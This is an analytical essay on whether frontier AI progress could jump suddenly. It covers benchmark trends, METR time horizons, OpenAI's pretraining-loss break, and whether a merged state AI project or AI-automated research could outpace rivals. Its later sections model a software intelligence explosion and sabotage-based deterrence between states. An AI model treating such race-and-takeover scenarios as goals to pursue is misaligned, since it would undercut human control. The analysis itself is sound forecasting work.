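Three American companies make the strongest public models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google. The gap between first and second is small. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and eight days later the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it on its main index.

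Other developers are months behind. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public model that can't be downloaded. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Microsoft AI (2026) described the model it introduced in June as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's most powerful model.

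A strict count therefore gives three frontier developers, and a looser one, including everyone within about six months, gives at least five.

### Money

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion soon afterward, according to *Financial Times* figures quoted by Willison (2026). The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. In November, The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion in three months. That is about twice Christiano's 2021 estimate of annual global spending on AI research. Much of OpenAI's money goes to serving customers, so research spending has grown less than this comparison suggests.

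Developers do not publish comparable figures for their computing power, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. We can therefore only illustrate how concentrated the field might be. If the three leaders had 25 percent of the spending each and five others had 5 percent each, the Herfindahl index would be

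3 × 0.25² + 5 × 0.05² = 0.20,

the same as for five equal rivals. Investment would be concentrated, because three companies would control three-quarters of it, but the field would still be contested.

However, most of the money has arrived very recently. If spending triples every year, all the earlier years together add up to only

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2

of what the field spends in the current year. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was almost three times as high as a year before, so for that company at least, growth on this scale is plausible. In the invented field with two rich rivals, another year added 5 percent to all past spending. Here it would add 200 percent. Frontier AI has rich competitors, as supporters of the argument say, but they may have had little time to use up the easy gains. The physicists who rushed into superconductors in late 1986 were in a similar position, and they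 found a large jump within weeks.

### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the improvement was worth

(174 − 169) / 14 = 0.36 years, or about four months.

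GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, so more than a month had passed since the last record, and the jump was three months at most.

Even that may be noise. Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for an earlier model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That is almost seven points, or half a year of progress, and more than the whole difference between the two records.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

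The trend is more certain than any one model's position on it. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, so a single model would have to be well above the trend before anyone could be sure that it had jumped.

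At this pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year. A moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard, ten years of progress at once, would multiply them by

2^(120/3.6) = about 11 billion,

which would take the best models from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of more than 30 million years. The absence of such a jump is no comfort. Even a three-month lead now means being able to do tasks about 1.8 times as long.

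### The speed-up of 2024

Both measures have started rising faster. The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. It dates a smaller, 40 percent speed-up in METR's horizons to October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each one predicted the following months. For the index, the time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines worked best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the older models.

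On a fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. This test gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in their recent training. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have tried hardest to improve. This is awkward for the argument from competition, because the jump came on the measures with the most direct effort. But the kind of effort had also just changed, as developers had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

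Individual companies have progressed less evenly than the industry as a whole. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up of 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. By then the industry's best score had been rising at OpenAI's faster rate for about a year, so it accelerated only once. If this reading is correct, competition smoothed progress at the frontier, because one company was advancing quickly while another was not. It also brought the acceleration forward, since Anthropic on its own would have reached it about a year later.

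METR studied the second speed-up with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains much of the gain, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

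A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reads the same scores differently, arguing that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. With so few models to plot, a jump followed by a modest increase in slope looks much like a larger increase in slope with no jump.

### A break in pretraining loss

One measure broke from its trend much more sharply. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Developers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

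L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record, measured on its own computer code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The first to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
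| An unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to these data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Over the nine months to November, the newer rate gives a fall of 0.117. At the old rate, that would have taken

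0.117 / 0.022 = about 5.3 years,

so OpenAI ended up about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. AlexNet's jump in image recognition was of similar size.

Unlike AlexNet's gain, this one came over several models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and kept improving through GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. The fall from 0.76 to 0.732 would have taken about 15 months at the old rate but only two at the new one, so the change was mainly in the rate of improvement. The graph by Cotra and colleagues is not enough to settle this by itself, because it uses two lines that meet at a point and so could not show a jump between them.

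The old trend was also unusually flat. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But it had fallen by 0.08 in the year or so between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 0.61 by November 2026, so OpenAI would still be behind the earlier trend. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and loss usually becomes harder to reduce as models improve, but the example shows how much the apparent break depends on the flat years before it.

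### Why the loss fell

The flat years suggest a simple explanation, which a commenter sets out in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply everything it had learned in the meantime and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. The commenter is not certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

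If it is right, OpenAI's loss behaved like a measure in a neglected field, even though OpenAI is one of the richest companies in a contested one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as boring work that received less attention than reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026. The startup Magic also seems to have found much room for improvement. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports a more than tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency. In Magic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark were 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2. Magic could not run the same tests on Claude, Gemini or GPT because their makers do not release the pretrained versions, so the leaders may have found similar improvements in private.

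Anthropic's record fits the same explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies test on different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

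Some of the break could come from the measurement. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. GPT-4o also split text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change may have hidden some progress in the flat years.

The choice of training text matters too. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports results from small models trained with combinations of the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Since OpenAI measured its loss on code, it could have lowered that loss partly by training on more or better code, without improving as much elsewhere.

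### Smooth totals, uneven parts

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's similar index shows a break in early 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer or chain of thought, and that using it better improves test scores without changing loss.

The opposite happened earlier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. The two had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index, a difference that equals about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased what models could do while hardly affecting their loss.

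OpenAI's models improved mostly through reinforcement learning while its pretraining stood still, and then pretraining began to improve quickly. Overall progress was smoother than progress in either part. Supporters of the argument expect this kind of averaging, but it gives limited protection against sudden jumps when there are only two large sources of progress, because both could surge in the same year.

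### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

The test was too new to have a trend, so nobody can say how many years of progress this represents. Before March, developers could practice only on a preview with a few games, released by the foundation in July 2025. The test was therefore still a fairly neglected measure in a contested field, and developers made the easy gains quickly. The 30-point difference between the two setups also means part of the improvement came from how people connected the model to the test, not from the model.

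A percentage score can also make steady improvement look abrupt. Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose that a is 1, that all the questions are equally hard, and that ability rises in equal steps from 5 below their difficulty to 3 above it. The scores are then

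| Ability minus difficulty | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |

Nearly half the test's tasks become solvable in a single step, even though the models' ability rises no faster than before. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is therefore weak evidence that underlying ability jumped. But people who depended on AI being unable to do such tasks had only eight months to adjust.

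### What an index can hide

A composite score can remain smooth while one skill leaps ahead. Suppose that an index is the plain average of 40 skills, each of which normally gains 14 points a year. If one of them makes ten years of progress at once, it gains 140 points, and the index gains

140 / 40 = 3.5 points,

or three months of ordinary progress. That is only half the width of the range that Epoch AI gives for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's method is more complicated than a plain average, but it also describes each model by a single ability, so one exceptional skill would have a limited effect.

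Two models with the same index score can also perform differently in practice. In November, Epoch AI gave recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

Loss has the same weakness because it averages over every token in a text. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that loss can follow a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, while performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. Researchers disagree about whether they can predict performance on individual tasks at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) describe in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* some studies that find simple trends after transforming the scores, and others that point to abilities that appear only in large models.

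Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate of decline since February, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the graph. A forecaster could have known roughly when the loss would reach 0.76 without knowing that this would matter to mathematicians.

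## Whether a single AI project could recreate the conditions of the bomb

Frontier AI has progressed fairly smoothly overall while several companies competed and released models within months of one another. A government could merge these companies into one secret project, which would then have few rivals, little public record and a state willing to pay for speed, as the Manhattan Project did. Whether it would also produce a jump depends mostly on how much faster the merged developer could progress.

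### The proposals

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Berg and Ho (2025) write in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in the following months. The commission wanted long contracts and public money for the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Its plan could have caused a surge of spending, but it didn't require any companies to merge.

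Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further earlier that year. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay on AGI, *Situational Awareness*, forecast that officials in Washington would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might help persuade them. He expected the developers, the big cloud companies and the government to form something like a joint venture, which would effectively merge the developers even if they formally remained separate companies.

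*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises that spending will rise enough to produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover must follow. A commenter on the piece defends the comparison with nuclear weapons on the grounds that both technologies require a step that is hard to carry out and easy to monitor: enriching uranium for the bomb and building a giant data center for AI. Electricity, aircraft and the internet had no such step.

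Others argue for state involvement on security grounds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States, and that the government can't let this continue.

The closest the government has come to starting such a project is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for research with AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to take part, but they kept building their own models and competing with one another. The Genesis Mission is therefore more like the wartime research office, which paid many organizations to work on many problems, than the project that built the bomb.

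In early December 2026, the leading developers were still separate, and the most prominent new proposals would slow them down rather than combine them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November. They include outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a speed limit that might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

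Of these plans, only Aschenbrenner's would clearly merge developers. Berg and Ho analyze a similar project, though they neither recommend nor predict it. In it, the government starts the project, pools the companies' computers, and spends about as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

### Christiano's condition

In his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano says he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, or ten times everything spent before. Merging AI projects would not by itself meet this condition, because it only puts the same money under one owner.

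Suppose the world now spends $100 billion a year on AI research and that the figure has tripled every year. Earlier years then add up to $50 billion, for a total of $150 billion so far. To reach Christiano's ratio, spending next year would have to be $1.5 trillion, or about 5 percent of American national income. Apollo took 0.8 percent at its peak, which Berg and Ho convert to about $244 billion today. A project of that size would spend 1.6 times the field's total so far. If private spending tripled again, it would reach $300 billion without such a project.

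On these assumptions, a state AI project on the largest scale the United States has tried in peacetime would hardly be a surge in spending, because private investment has already surged. In 1942, by contrast, there was almost no private spending on fission.

Extra money also buys less progress when skilled researchers are scarce. Christiano imagined investment so large that their supply would be the main limit on progress. A project with ten times the money would then mostly raise salaries and buy computers.

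Yudkowsky raised a different danger in his later comments on the exchange. He wrote that if the path to AGI is obvious and needs no huge factory, the biggest actor to see it first "could just rush down the whole road". A merged project would be the biggest actor by design. He was worried about the size of the largest single effort, which also seemed to matter most in Go and protein prediction.

### What pooling computers would buy

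Suppose that k equal developers pool their computing power, and that the computing used in the largest training run normally grows g-fold a year. The merged project can at once start a run k times as large as any of its members could. One developer alone would have needed

ln k / ln g

years to reach that size. With five developers and fourfold growth, this gives

ln 5 / ln 4 = about 1.2 years.

Berg and Ho reach nearly the same answer. They estimate that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of progress. This gain comes only once, because after the merger the project can grow only as fast as it gets new chips.

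Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a project that also had spending on the scale of Apollo could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would be about 500 times the size of the largest known at the time. It would need the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in AI data centers, and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could find the power by giving the project priority over other customers. But they assumed a start in 2025, and more than half of the time they allowed has now passed.

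These are years of growth in computing, which is only one source of progress in AI. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software reduces the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If computing also grows fourfold, a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a 24-fold increase in computing with no change in software. Pooling five developers' computers is then worth

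ln 5 / ln(4 × 6) = 0.51 years,

or about six months. Nobody outside the companies knows the current value of g, and the table shows how much it matters.

| Yearly growth in training computing | Pooling gain in years of computing growth | Pooling gain in months of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.2 | 6 |
| Twofold | 2.3 | 8 |
| None | No limit, as one developer would never catch up | 11 |

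If overall progress is now about twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the gains from pooling in the last column should be roughly halved, to between three and eleven months. That is more than the current gap between the two best companies and would matter a great deal in so fast a field, but it is far short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump.

The merged companies would also share their secrets. If each of five developers had a private improvement that made training 30 percent more efficient, and all five worked together perfectly, each company would gain the other four:

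1.3⁴ = 2.9 times.

At 24-fold progress a year, this equals another four months of progress. The real gain would probably be smaller, because companies working on the same kind of model tend to find overlapping improvements.

### If algorithms matter more than computers

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Berg and Ho put Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

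Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports one of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so most of the improvement came after pretraining.

If Kaplan is right, a state project would gain less from seizing computers than the simple formula suggests, because it would also need new ideas. A government can take over a data center in a day, but it can't get new ideas by ordering people to have them.

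However, this evidence comes from one company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. Other developers may still rely more heavily on computing power.

Researchers also need computers to find better algorithms, since most ideas fail and only experiments can show which ones work. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as partly a by-product of investment in computing. In such a model, giving one project more computers also speeds up its algorithmic progress, so some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms may be due to computing.

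Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that puts numbers on this. The rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

A company that suddenly had five times the research computing but the same staff would progress about 2.1 times as fast (5^0.45). If it also had five times the staff, it would progress five times as fast. Either change would raise the company's rate of progress, unlike a larger training run, which would give it a head start.

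The merged project should be compared with all five companies working separately, not with just one of them. If the companies had been making the same discoveries in secret, merging them would end the duplication and could speed up progress at the frontier almost fivefold. A merger would add little if they had been trying different things and copying one another's successes within months. The amount of overlap in their research probably matters more to the value of a merger than the number of chips does, but nobody has measured it.

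Kaplan's figures also suggest a way in which money alone might produce something close to a jump. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 2,000 times as large as one of 10²⁶. At 24-fold progress a year, that is worth

ln 2,000 / ln 24 = about 2.4 years

in a single step. Companies probably keep their models small partly because larger ones cost more to run for millions of customers. A state that wanted one extremely capable model would not have the same reason to hold back. The estimate assumes that present methods still work at 2,000 times the scale and that the project can find enough useful training data, both of which are doubtful. Even then, the jump would be smaller than those in Go.

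### What outsiders would see

If the merged project kept improving at the current rate but released nothing for a year, its next public model would score 14 points higher on the Epoch index than the last one and do tasks about ten times as long. This would look like a sudden jump to everyone except the staff, who would have seen the progress week by week.

Under AI Impacts' rule, which subtracts the time since the last record, this would not be a jump. It would be one only if the project had moved faster than the old trend or other developers had kept setting public records in the meantime. If the project had moved at twice the old rate, for example, the release would be a jump of one year. The rule is sensible for studying technology but is a poor guide to how prepared people would be.

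Competing companies already hide much of their progress. Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, but thought the visible steps would depend on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up and no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

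Competition is one reason for this secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from METR's assessment because the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". A merged project justified by national security would probably tell the public less, because it would be hiding its work from foreign governments, although having no domestic competitors might in principle let it disclose more.

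Companies also have to sell their models to pay for the next ones, so they can't wait long to release them. Millions of customers then discover what each model can do and where it fails. A publicly funded project could skip selling to customers, as the builders of the atomic bomb did. Outside evaluators with access to the project could warn the government, but they would be a poor substitute for millions of users.

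### When AI does the research

A single developer could come to dominate AI research without a merger if its own AI did much of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of a company's research that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own models provided the ratings.

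If this meant that AI had automated 26 percent of the work, the formulas from Davidson's 2023 report would put the increase in output between

1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times and 1 / 0.74³ = 2.5 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a much larger effect on researchers, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled in speed. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unpublished parts of its report on Anthropic.

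1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computing. If only algorithms sped up, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as people alone would provide.

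Anthropic's staff informally estimate the figure at about twelve. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring more people, however many. This estimate can be consistent with the 26 percent because AI may also greatly speed up work that people lead.

If it is even roughly right, Christiano's limit on skilled labor is disappearing. A developer with enough computers can now buy more research labor by running more copies of its AI, so a sudden concentration of money is more powerful than it was in 2021.

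There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but that its estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company will also give its researchers more computers as they become more productive.

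An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that software progress became 2.5 times as fast. With no extra computing, labor must have risen

2.5^(1/0.55) = 5.3 times.

If research computing also doubled relative to its trend, labor need only have risen threefold.

nostalgebraist suggests that AI assistance may not be needed to explain the acceleration at all, because Anthropic may simply have gained from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier speed-up, since they were not yet good enough.

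Even a tenfold gain in research productivity would not necessarily leave the field with one effective competitor. Suppose that five developers have equal staff, and that one has AI that makes its researchers ten times as productive while the others have none. That developer does 10/14, or 71 percent, of the field's research, and the Herfindahl index for research labor rises from 0.20 to 0.53, though nobody's share of spending has changed. But if the other four have AI that makes their researchers five times as productive, the leader does only a third of the research and the index is 0.22. This second case is closer to the truth as long as rivals are months apart and can rent one another's models. The first becomes more likely if a leader stops selling its best model and uses it only for its own research.

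Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has modelled what happens if AI does all of the research. In the work of Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, the result depends on r, the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If the amount of hardware is fixed and does not hold up experiments, each doubling of efficiency takes

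2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches some physical limit. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer and progress slows down.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that such a process had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Ten years of progress in one would look much like a moderate jump to outsiders, though the AI would have made it in many small steps.

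The past data may make r look too high. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, so part of what looks like better software may come from more computing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for such an explosion, but only slightly. He argues that companies probably remeasure their progress every few months, and that the size of their training runs changes little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would test this guess.

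### Reasons a single project might not jump

A merger reduces the number of people who decide what to try. If ten independent laboratories each have a 1 percent chance of trying a very strange idea, the chance that at least one of them tries it is nearly 10 percent. Under one set of managers, it might be only 1 percent, unless they deliberately fund work they don't believe in. A merged AI project would therefore be less likely to make an unexpected discovery in any given year, but if it did, perhaps nobody else would be close to making the same one.

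The merger would also take time. Researchers would have to agree on methods, combine incompatible software and perhaps wait for security clearances. If this took six months, it would cancel the six-month gain from pooling computers. Berg and Ho add that very large training runs need a series of smaller test runs first, and more money can't shorten that series much. They suspect this is part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than the company expected.

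Secrets might not stay secret for long. Putting all the best methods in one organization means fewer buildings to guard, but a spy who gets in can steal everything. Even without spies, rivals catch up quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a rival with one-fifth of the project's computing could match the project's present abilities in

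ln 5 / ln 60 = 0.39 to ln 5 / ln 16 = 0.58 years,

or about five to seven months. By then the project would have moved on, so this limits its lead more than its speed. Catching up would also be harder if the project published nothing, since rivals can learn a lot from public models.

An American merger would still leave foreign competitors in the race, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American AGI project would provoke China to sabotage it or to race harder. They expect the great powers instead to deter one another by being ready to disable any rival's bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

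If they are right, a state could not make a large jump undisturbed. But deterrence works only if the other side notices the project in time. Satellites can easily spot a gigantic data center but not a better algorithm, so deterrence becomes less reliable the more progress depends on algorithms, as Kaplan believes it does.

A project without close rivals could also choose to go slowly. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that merging the Western developers would end the race among them but might intensify the race with China, so the overall effect on racing is unclear. They are also unsure whether a merger would improve security. They are more confident that it would concentrate power dangerously, so they tentatively oppose it.

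A lead of six months would be long enough for two or three of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei proposes. A cautious director could use them to test each version before building the next, and could publish the results, so progress might be more gradual than it is under competition. Another director with the same computers and staff could put everything into one enormous training run and tell nobody until it was finished. In a single project, the size of the steps could depend on one person's decision rather than on the choices of several companies that cannot hold each other back.
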